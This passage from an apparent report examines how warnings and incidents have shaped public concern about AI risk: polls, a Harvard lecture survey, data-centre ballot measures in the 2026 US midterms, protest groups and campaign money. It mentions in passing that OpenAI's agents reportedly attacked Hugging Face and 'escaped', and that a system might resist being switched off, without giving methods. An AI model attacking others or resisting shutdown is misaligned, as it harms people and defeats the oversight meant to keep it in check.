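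Many of the articles define AI by comparing it with people, and treat progress as a contest that humans are losing. A sizable share connect loss of control with AI having consciousness, sentience or a will of its own, usually without showing how a machine could acquire them. Calculations of the date and probability of disaster are also common. Bareis and colleagues think these figures make guesses seem precise.

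Almost none of the articles discuss what AI development depends on, such as chips, money, data centres and politics, or who owns them. Only one explicitly examines the interests and power of large technology companies. In it, Leggett compares an uncontrollable AI with capitalism and argues that people have already built a "corporate market machine" that manipulates individuals better than any human could.

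This supports DAIR's point about responsibility. If researchers describe AI as an agent that grows by itself, readers will not learn that a few companies decide how fast to build it, or that a law could change their decision. It also identifies a weakness in some of the arguments, because a system needs neither consciousness nor hatred to resist being switched off.

The review is less informative about the field as a whole. It refers to "many" papers or "a considerable proportion" but rarely gives numbers, so readers cannot tell whether sentience appears in 15 of the 81 articles or in 50. Much research on AI safety appears first as preprints or company reports, which the search did not cover. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that critical scholars seem to publish elsewhere too. Their search terms may also have missed relevant articles, since an article on the power of AI companies need not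 mention extinction or rogue AI. They also take a position of their own, concluding that AI catastrophe is closer to a "wishful worry" than to a plausible future that policymakers should prioritise. But the danger could be large even if all 81 articles argue for it badly. Their search also predates the Hugging Face attack by almost two years.

### The panic argument

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) make the opposite complaint about regulation in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*. A technopanic is an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. The authors object to exaggeration that frightens politicians into strict rules, which could prevent useful inventions. They accept that AI can pose real threats and that many critics are level-headed. They wrote the paper for the Abundance Institute, an American group that wants fewer obstacles to new technology.

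Weiss-Blatt and colleagues blame the news media for much of it. In early 2023 a *New York Times* columnist described how Microsoft's Bing chatbot had tried to break up his marriage, and the open letters followed within weeks. News outlets then competed for the most alarming headline, until *Time* put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also claim that existential risk "gets most of the attention", but Allaham and colleagues' figures contradict this, at least for the period as a whole.

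The argument is strongest against the proposed remedies. If a rule prevents a new medicine, nobody can identify the patients the medicine would have saved, so frightened legislators are likely to underestimate the rule's harm. Enforcing a worldwide halt could also be dangerous. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and a reader who thinks extinction is unlikely could reasonably consider the airstrike a greater danger than the data centre.

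But Weiss-Blatt and colleagues' examples of extreme rhetoric include fairly sober claims. They quote Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that a superintelligence would probably destroy humanity because it was competent and had the wrong goals, not because it had turned evil. This may be false, but it is calmer than *The Terminator* and corrects the film's main mistake. Calling it panic assumes that the danger is small, which is what the two sides disagree about. Weiss-Blatt continues the criticism in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), where she complains that a documentary puts Yudkowsky, whom she calls a Harry Potter fan fiction author, beside the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. That objection to his credentials would not apply to Hinton or Bengio.

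By the end of 2024, there was limited evidence for the prediction that the warnings would lead to bad law. Techdirt's *2024* (2024), a review of that year's AI panic, names the EU's AI Act and SB 1047 as its two cautionary examples. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before the warnings of 2023, mainly to deal with present harms. Negotiators later added duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, and the warnings may have contributed to that. SB 1047 never became law. The review also says that the panic peaked and then fell, which suggests that alarming language can provoke resistance to regulation as well as demand for it.

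Since then the complaint has moved to the American states. The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* criticises the states' broad frameworks and compliance duties. It contrasts them with Thierer's own rule, which is to let people experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and to deal with specific abuses through targeted laws. After the Hugging Face attack, that rule might allow requirements on how companies contain their AI agents. It would probably still exclude a ban on superintelligence, because nobody has built superintelligence yet. The rule is sensible for most technologies, since people can correct mistakes after seeing them. But it leads to the opposite conclusion from the principle in *Big Bang, Low Bar* when nobody would survive to correct the mistake.

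## Whether warnings and incidents have raised public concern

Polls don't clearly show that the warnings have alarmed people, as anyone who calls them a panic assumes. In September 2026, large majorities of Americans told pollsters that they were concerned about AI's threat to human survival and that it was developing too fast. But pollsters had heard similar answers in 2023, and by September 2026 people were reacting to an actual attack by AI systems as well as to warnings about future ones. The effect of a warning is easier to see when everyone in a room hears the same one.

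### A public lecture at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a lecture at Harvard University on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin raised counterarguments, for instance that language models learn from human writing, so they may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI. Kestin and Soares surveyed people anonymously before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

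The main question was how likely future AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if the companies developing it were largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

The median, or middle estimate, makes the change look bigger than it was because it could only move by a whole range at a time. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one the second time, and 6 chose a lower one. How far people moved depended on how much they had already heard about the subject.

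| Heard about the risk before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares conclude that such events are most likely to change the minds of newcomers. That is plausible, but the table includes only 15 newcomers, and the fall among experts comes from two of them. The survey also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when someone who had just found an argument convincing may have decided that they had known little about it.

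The bigger problem is that people who choose to attend a talk about AI causing human extinction are not typical. Before the talk, their median estimate of the risk was 50%, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%. Of the audience, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The study therefore can't show how the talk would affect people who would never have attended it. Their concern might rise more because it starts lower, or they might dismiss the speaker. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the results would overstate the effect.

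The study also had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the arguments. As Kestin and Soares acknowledge, people who have just spent an hour with a speaker who is sure of disaster may feel that they are expected to give a higher number. Some may also change their answer just because they have had time to think. An audience at a lecture on another subject could have answered the same questions twice for comparison. Soares also both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. The survey ended that evening, and any effect may have worn off within a week.

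The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, ran earlier tests of this kind in 2023. It showed articles and videos about extinction risk to people recruited online in the United States and the Netherlands, and afterwards more of them named AI as a possible cause of human extinction. Like the readers of Hou and colleagues' Doomsday packet, these people had not sought out the subject, which makes them a better guide to the general public than the Harvard audience. Warnings can evidently change people's views a little in the short run, but most of the public encounters them among many other news items.

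### The polls of September 2026

Pollsters surveyed Americans about AI five times between 13 and 28 September. Public First, a London firm commissioned by Politico, asked how great a risk AI posed of destroying humanity (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026). The Quinnipiac University Poll's interviewers asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The other three polls dealt with the pace of development. YouGov ran one (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026), Reuters and Ipsos ran another (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*), and the Associated Press ran the third with NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

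| Poll | Dates in September | Adults | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 | 2,064 | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity 17%, significant risk 20%, moderate risk 26% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 | 2,051 | Slow AI down; very few would stop it completely |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 | 1,277 | Slowing down would be a good thing 55%, a bad thing 13% |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 | 1,202 | Very concerned about human survival 38%, somewhat concerned 35% |
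| AP-NORC | 24–28 | 2,140 | AI is developing too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

The margins of error for the last four are between 2.5 and 3.5 percentage points, far too small to overturn any of the majorities. The AP-NORC result deserves more weight because NORC selects its panel at random from the population, whereas many online polls rely on volunteers.

News outlets reported the Quinnipiac figure as 73% of Americans fearing for human survival, but those people don't necessarily all expect machines to take over. Someone who fears that a terrorist will design a virus with a chatbot can also truthfully say that AI may threaten human survival. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS also found more people worried about misuse than about AI acting on its own, though a majority worried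 about each.

People who wanted a slowdown still saw reasons to keep developing AI. According to CBS News, most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and many hoped for medical discoveries. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, however, 73% thought developing AI safely and responsibly was more important than staying ahead of other countries, while 23% thought the opposite. About a third of the people in that poll were unsure whether slowing down would be good or bad, or skipped the question, even though the companies' calls for a slowdown had been widely reported.

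People on the left and right differed more clearly over what to do about AI than over how dangerous it is. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said that AI was developing too fast. In the Politico poll, 17% of people on both the left and the right thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 58% of the left wanted a pause, compared with 44% of the right.

### Comparison with earlier polls

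Pollsters can measure a rise in concern only by repeating the same question, and few have done so. Most comparisons over time therefore use questions that are similar but not identical. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) identify the lack of high-quality tracking studies as one of the main gaps in the field. They also warn that results depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing.

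Some earlier polls had already found high levels of concern. In May 2023, Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that 61% of respondents believed AI could threaten civilisation. That summer, 76% of voters polled by the AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours tighter rules, thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In August 2025, almost a year before the attack on Hugging Face, Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) found that 67% thought AI would have unpredictable consequences that people could not ultimately control.

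Polls also found support for caution. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) describes an Axios Harris poll in which 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid development. By May 2026, 71% said in an Economist/YouGov poll that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports Quinnipiac polls from spring 2025 and spring 2026 on whether AI would do more harm than good.

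| Opinion | Earlier polls | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI could threaten civilisation or human survival | 61% (Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023), 76% (AI Policy Institute, summer 2023) | 73% concerned (Quinnipiac) |
| AI is developing too fast | 71% (Economist/YouGov, May 2026) | 64% (AP-NORC) |
| Care matters more than speed | 77% (Axios Harris, 2025), about 80% (Fox News, December 2025) | 73% (Reuters/Ipsos) |
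| AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), both Quinnipiac | 53% (Quinnipiac) |

The last row is the only one in which the same pollster repeated the same question. Pessimism about daily life rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026, then stayed level through a summer of alarming news. In the other rows the wording and samples differ, so a gap of five or ten points means little. Still, no row shows a large change over the summer, and at least one should if the summer had transformed opinion.

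Other repeated questions also suggest that attitudes worsened before the summer's events or independently of them. Gallup (2026) found that Americans became more negative about AI in 2026 after two years of becoming more positive, with the sharpest change among young adults. They had become more sceptical about AI's effect on jobs and about how businesses use it. Feeling better informed does not explain the change, because in Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) the share who felt they knew a good amount or a great deal about AI was 47% in April 2025 and 45% in March 2026. Over the summer itself, the share in the Reuters/Ipsos poll who said that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest figure since the question began in March. A three-point difference between samples of this size could easily be chance.

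Worry may have become more intense without becoming more widespread. In spring 2023, 18% of Americans told YouGov they were very concerned that AI might end the human race. In September 2026, 38% told Quinnipiac they were very concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. Quinnipiac's wording is milder and so easier to agree with, which may explain much of the difference.

A headline about a first can also mislead. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news report, says that AI has entered Americans' ten greatest fears for the first time. In the survey it cites, which Chapman University ran in April 2026, 51.9% were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm politics and 49.7% that it would harm the economy. The researchers had added the AI questions only that year, so AI could not have made the list before.

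### How the question changes the answer

Depending on the question, the share of Americans who took the danger of extinction seriously in 2026 was anywhere from 17% to 73%.

The lowest figure is from Politico's poll, in which 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. *NEW POLL* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. In Politico's poll, 37% thought the risk was at least "significant", and 63% thought it was at least "moderate". Quinnipiac's 73% is higher still, but it required only some concern about something that could happen. These answers are compatible, because a person who sees a one in twenty chance of extinction could call the risk moderate and be quite worried, but would not call extinction likely.

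The number also depends on whether the question mentions AI. Early in 2026 YouGov asked people how concerned they were that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned. Some of the other 59% may not have been thinking of AI.

The danger of a rogue AI destroying civilisation ranked much lower in a survey for Anthropic, coming last of 20 harms. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, far more than any of the other polls did. According to Anthropic (2026), 64% were worried about job loss, 56% about people losing the ability to think for themselves, and 52% about misinformation. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports a figure of 27% for a rogue AI, taken from Anthropic's chart.

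Rogue AI came last even though people did not have to choose between worries. They flagged every harm on a list of 20 that concerned them personally, and rated how worried they were. Anthropic counted even "somewhat worried" as worried, much as Quinnipiac did to reach its 73% figure.

So something else must explain the gap between 27% and 73%. The Anthropic survey described a more extreme outcome, and it took place more than half a year before the attack on Hugging Face. It also asked about personal concern, which may make people think of their own jobs before the fate of civilisation. People reading a list of 20 items may pass over the ones that sound like film plots, whereas someone asked about human survival by an interviewer has to answer. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

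More than half of people favour slowing AI development in polls that ask only about a slowdown, but fewer choose it when they have to pick from several measures. When Anthropic asked people to pick the three measures that would best ensure AI benefits humanity, only 27% included slowing AI development, behind legal liability for companies (47%), putting safety before growth (44%) and independent watchdogs (29%). Many people seem to like the idea of a slowdown but like other measures more. More strikingly, 25% of voters in Jain's poll both thought that AI would probably cause extinction and left it out of their two most important issues.

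Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated dangers one at a time, which measures concern rather than priority. Campaigners therefore can't use a rating to prove that the public puts AI first, nor can sceptics use a low ranking to prove that people are not worried.

Support for halting development varies in the same way. In the CBS poll, very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Politico offered only two options, and 48% said that AI was already good enough and companies should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% said companies should continue for the sake of the benefits. Many who would have chosen "slow down" must have settled for the pause or said they didn't know.

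Support is higher still when a poll presents one proposal and asks whether people agree. In an October 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety was proven. The institute campaigns for such a ban, so it had an interest in a high number, though there is no sign that it tampered with the answers. Common Dreams reports that more than two-thirds of likely voters backed Sanders and Casar's plan when the polling firm Data for Progress described it to them in September. People tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding proposal when nobody mentions an alternative, and "until safety is proven" makes a pause sound temporary. Polls that also offered a slowdown are therefore a better guide to how many voters would accept a halt.

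### Opinion outside the United States

Politico's poll covered Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany as well as the United States, with more than 2,000 people in each country. According to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report, 55% to 65% of people in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. On average, 12% thought this was almost certain, somewhat fewer than in the United States. Support for a pause varied little, from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain.

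*Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, from the Romanian outlet Digi24, interprets these results as a panic that began in Silicon Valley and has spread across the West. The poll cannot show that, because Public First asked everyone in the same three days and had no earlier results to compare. Germans, for example, may have been just as worried the year before.

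The firm Russian Field and the science website Naked Science asked Russians a more balanced question. Their online survey of 1,800 adults, conducted from 3 to 6 November 2026, asked whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 18% considered the fears definitely justified, 41% more or less justified, and 31% exaggerated. A majority therefore considered the fears at least more or less justified, even though the question gave them an easy way to dismiss the danger.

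Russians over 60 were the most likely to call the fears justified, at 68%, compared with 49% of those under 30. The Los Angeles Times reports the opposite pattern in the United States on a related question, with people under 30 more concerned about the speed of AI than those over 60. Dreksler and colleagues report that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in the West. The American polls are therefore a poor guide to world opinion.

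### What could have caused the concern

The September polls followed two months of alarming news about AI. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In early September, a researcher at Anthropic resigned because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity, and his colleague Evan Hubinger said publicly that the chance of this happening within a decade was more than 10%. On 12 September, the day before Politico's poll began, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with him.

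The polls cannot separate these influences because people encountered all of them within a few weeks. The companies' calls for a slowdown may have had more influence than the attack on Hugging Face. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed news of the calls, whereas most participants in Engagious's August tests had never heard of the attack. This evidence is weak, because people often claim to have followed news they barely noticed, and the Engagious groups may not have been typical. Reports on the calls also tended to mention the attack, so many people may have learned of both from the same article.

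The public learns about even well-known incidents through other people's accounts. Almost nobody witnessed the attack, so people heard about it from journalists who wrote that agents had "escaped", from companies with reputations to protect, and from Sanders, who used it to argue for a ban. Anyone who told a pollster in September that they were worried about rogue AI was reacting both to the attack and to someone's interpretation of it.

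Concern about jobs is a third possible cause, and it long predates July. CBS found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of it. Fearing for their work may make people more willing to believe that AI is dangerous in general, or pessimistic people may expect the worst about everything. Public opinion could also have influenced the companies, since executives who read the spring polls had a commercial reason to sound cautious by September.

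The cause of the largest recorded shift in American opinion on AI is also unclear. For several years the Pew Research Center (2026) has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and two years later it was still about 50%. Those eight months included the rapid spread of ChatGPT, the letter asking for a six-month pause, and the extinction statement, so the increase could be due to the warnings or to the chatbot.

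### How researchers could separate events from framing

Asking the same people the same questions repeatedly would help show whether warnings and incidents have raised concern. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about 1,300 Americans its core questions about AI in February and March 2026, and asked a similar number in June and July, when few people can have known about OpenAI's part in the attack. Another round with the same wording would show how far opinion has moved since, but not why it moved.

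A survey that interviews a few hundred people every day could better show which event raised concern. If concern jumped in the days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, the likely cause would be the attack and its first coverage. If it jumped only after Amodei's essay in September, the likely cause would be his warning. Daily interviews still cannot separate the effects of two stories that break on the same day, and they may miss an effect that builds over months.

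An experiment with four randomly assigned texts would most clearly separate the effect of an event from the effect of its framing. One text would describe the attack in plain language, and another would describe the same attack and call it an emergency. The other two would leave the attack out, and only one of them would use emergency language about AI. Comparing the texts with and without the attack would show the effect of the event, and comparing the plain and emergency versions would show the effect of the framing. The researchers would ask about AI both on its own and in a ranking with other issues, repeat the questions a month later, and give participants a chance to act, such as by writing to their representative.

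Such an experiment would need about 3,200 people, 1,600 on each side of the comparison, to have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference on a question that splits the public roughly in half. Testing whether emergency language works better after an incident would take about four times as many, because it means comparing two differences. Many participants will already have heard of the attack on Hugging Face, which would make the result less clear. Researchers could instead write the questionnaire in advance and run the experiment in the first days after the next incident, before most people have heard of it or decided what to call it.

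## Whether concern has become political action

The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave Americans a chance to act on their worries about AI, less than four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and towns in ten states voted on data centres.

Surveys of those voters seem to disagree about how much AI mattered. NBC's exit poll found that 23% called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor (cited in Lundry, 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*). Mills reports that a week later Brent Buchanan, of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote".

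### How 56% and 1% can both be right

In NBC's poll, voters rated each issue separately and could call all of them important. Government corruption got a high rating from 90% of voters, the cost of living from 89%, the war in Iran from 74%, immigration enforcement from 73%, and AI and data centres from 56%. The average voter therefore gave a high rating to nearly four of the five issues. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) took the poll to mean that data centres were "a top issue" for a majority, but AI and data centres came well behind the other four issues.

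Cygnal seems to have asked each person to choose one issue. Buchanan's phrase "bottom option" suggests they chose from a list, though he gave the figure at an online event and Mills does not report the wording of the question. Cygnal's older *Survey of Likely 2026 General Election Voters* (2025) also suggests this, because inflation and the economy were the top concern with only 23%, a typical result when each person can name one issue. If people could choose only one, a voter who cares most about food prices and quite a lot about AI would count only towards food prices.

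Other surveys fit this explanation. The New York Times/Siena and Gallup results below come from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and the AP and TrueDot results come from Lundry.

| Survey | What people did | Result for AI, data centres or both |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Rated each issue | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| AP Voter Poll | Rated each issue | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot, October | Named their most important issue | 3%, 14th of 15 issues |
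| New York Times/Siena, October | Named their most important issue | Under 1% |
| Gallup | Ranked issues | 10th of 11 |
| Cygnal, after the election | Apparently chose from a list | 1% |

OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey and had reason to welcome a low number, but the New York Times and Siena found an even lower one. TrueDot also tested the effect of wording. It asked a random half of its 1,952 registered voters how much the candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% said data centres had influenced them. Many people will say an issue influenced them if the question assumes it did. The yes-or-no question may understate the influence, because people who were only slightly influenced might say no.

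The state results also suggest that the 56% reflects a general mood. Ohio had 21 local measures and a Senate race full of adverts about data centres, yet 55% of its voters called AI and data centres crucial or major, according to the Cato Institute, only slightly more than the 53% in Mississippi.

Voters want something done about AI even though they give it a low priority. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Politicians could therefore regulate AI without annoying many voters, though few would abandon them for ignoring it.

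### Forty of 41 local votes

By Ballotpedia's count, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local contests. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota. About three-quarters of the 430 people who voted there turned down a proposal to make large industrial projects go through a public hearing and an outside review. Sanders used Lundry's count of 46 wins out of 47. Lundry's tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), draws on county election offices and local news as well as Ballotpedia, which may explain the extra measures.

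Referendums on data centres spread within months. Port Washington, a Wisconsin city with a data centre project that Trump supported, held the first in the country in April 2026 and approved limits on future projects by about two to one (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*). That month, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed only five measures for the year. More than half of the data centre measures on the November ballot began as citizens' initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

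The Cato Institute cautions that 21 of the measures were in Ohio and that they varied in kind. Lundry's breakdown shows how much.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory question on allowing data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Decision on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary pause (all in Maine) | 7 | 74% |
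| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Planning rule that does not mention data centres | 5 | 51% |
| Condition on tax breaks | 1 | 87% |

Only four measures were outright bans, and ten had no legal force. The concentration in Ohio matters less, because the landslides were just as large elsewhere. Alhambra, a Californian city of 80,000, voted 83% to secure its ban, and Morgan County in Illinois voted 88% for restrictions. A more serious problem is that these places were not typical, since a town usually gets a measure on the ballot because its residents are already angry enough to collect signatures. The 47 contests also drew only about 260,000 votes in total, while more than 100 million Americans vote in a midterm. But national polls by NBC and CBS both found 76% of voters against having a data centre in their community, so towns without a measure might well have voted the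 same way.

The votes have less practical effect than their margins suggest. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* advises developers that state law often protects approved projects. It adds that existing data centres may become more valuable, since new limits will keep competitors out. The owners who benefit will include some of the large technology companies that voters wanted to stop.

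### What voters objected to

People in Ohio told WVXU that they were already making hard choices about money and feared what they would have to cut if electricity bills kept rising (*Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*, 2026). Others objected to noise, pollution, water use and officials who had kept plans from them. On the other side, the Ohio Chamber of Commerce warned that towns would lose jobs and tax revenue, but Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) lists doubts about job creation among the public's complaints.

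Two surveys roughly show how often people objected to AI itself. In TrueDot's, 23% of voters named higher electricity bills as their worry about data centres, 15% harms from AI, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. An August survey asked 1,000 adults to explain their opposition in their own words. According to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% distrust of AI and the industry, and 10% utility costs. The surveys differ on bills, perhaps because a prompt reminds people of them, but in both only about one person in seven mentioned AI. That group includes people worried about jobs or privacy as well as catastrophe. One of them wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which is close to what Sanders asks for.

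The reasons people give for opposing data centres may be incomplete. If they objected only to their bills, money should solve the problem, and Trump suggested that developers pay local people a "dividend". But Holzman's *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* reports a poll of 2,500 registered voters by the energy news site Heatmap, in which most said they would refuse a one-off payment of any size. A majority also thought AI companies had more control over the government than oil companies, banks or drug companies did. A hypothetical payment is easy to refuse, but residents of Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, compared a developer's real offer of $10,000 each to a bribe. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the data centres themselves.

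The council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centres. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but voters still overturned all four rezonings, by about 80%. They may have wanted to rebuke the council, or to stop the next developer from using the same land.

Distrust of companies and councils is different from fear of losing control of AI. Someone who wanted to slow AI down would have as much reason to oppose a data centre in another state as one nearby, because both can train the same models. But in a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, 65% opposed a data centre in their own town and 52% opposed them in the state, while opinion on data centres nationally was evenly split at 40% each. In an October survey of more than 2,500 Americans, however, about two-thirds opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, according to iDNES.cz's Czech report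 *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*.

Trump's strongest supporters were more likely to oppose a nearby data centre than to want advanced AI paused. In a CNBC poll quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), 40% of people who identified with his MAGA movement opposed a data centre within ten miles of their home and 29% supported one. In the same group, 27% wanted to pause advanced AI, while nearly 55% wanted companies to keep developing it as Congress worked on rules. Nobody voted on AI itself in November, and the Cato Institute calls the data centre measures the closest AI came to being on the ballot. Those measures are good evidence that people will vote against something AI companies want, but weak evidence that they will vote to prevent a catastrophe.

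### Whether data centres decided any races

PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who had campaigned against data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown ran adverts calling his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio", and won by about five points. The Republicans' Senate campaign committee had reportedly called the issue "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" in a memo.

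The August survey found that opponents of data centres were more likely to intend to vote Democratic, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. This suggests that the issue may have moved votes, but voters also adopt the positions of candidates they already like. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area and still voted mainly for Republicans. In a separate analysis of its exit polls, CBS News (2026) attributes the Democrats' victory to the economy, the cost of living and dissatisfaction with Trump. Opposition to data centres may have decided a close race or two, but Democrats would probably have done well without it.

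### Protest groups and the missing movement

People who fear catastrophe had been protesting for longer, but in far smaller numbers. PauseAI campaigns to halt development of the most capable models, and Stop AI opposes superintelligence. In 2025 a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike. One of them, Michael Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's offices in London because he thought a one-day protest was too easy to ignore. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, had said that its protests were often very small because people who really understood the issue "tend to not like protesting". Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* collects several explanations for why no larger movement had formed.

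The simplest explanation is that most people in AI safety had not tried to build a mass movement. They took jobs in AI companies, governments and think tanks, where they could influence decisions directly. A report by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, described this advocacy as "disconnected from broader public energy". Some of them also thought a mass movement would do harm. The writer Anton Leicht expected it to settle on crude or unworkable demands and to link sober organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters". His worry about being linked with such protesters became more credible when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that an activist had allegedly made. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned violence.

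The possible allies also wanted different things. Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the Social Change Lab report, says the climate movement could unite many kinds of groups because they all wanted to limit warming. Striking Hollywood writers, neighbours of a data centre and researchers who study superintelligence share no such aim. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, feared that an alliance would be "overwhelmed by passionate people" who understood the problem poorly, citing arguments over data centres' water use as an example.

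These are the opinions of people inside the field, and none of them could test which obstacle mattered most. The local votes of 2026 count against one possible explanation, that the public was too apathetic to organise. Residents who knew little about AI collected signatures and won within a few months. They had a planned building to oppose and a voting date, neither of which PauseAI could offer. They also won without sharing an aim beyond their own town.

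Among prominent political figures, the coalition is already broad. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, which puts him on the same side as Sanders. Their agreement makes the cause harder to dismiss as left-wing. But if CNBC's figures are right, only about a quarter of the MAGA movement wanted even a pause, so most of the movement does not share Bannon's position.

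### Money on both sides

AI investors and executives paid for much of the opposing campaign. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. Its affiliates supported candidates in both parties. Elon Musk spent $474 million, according to Mother Jones, more than any individual had ever given in a single election cycle. His money went to Republicans and conservative groups as well as pro-AI candidates, so a large part of it may have had little to do with AI.

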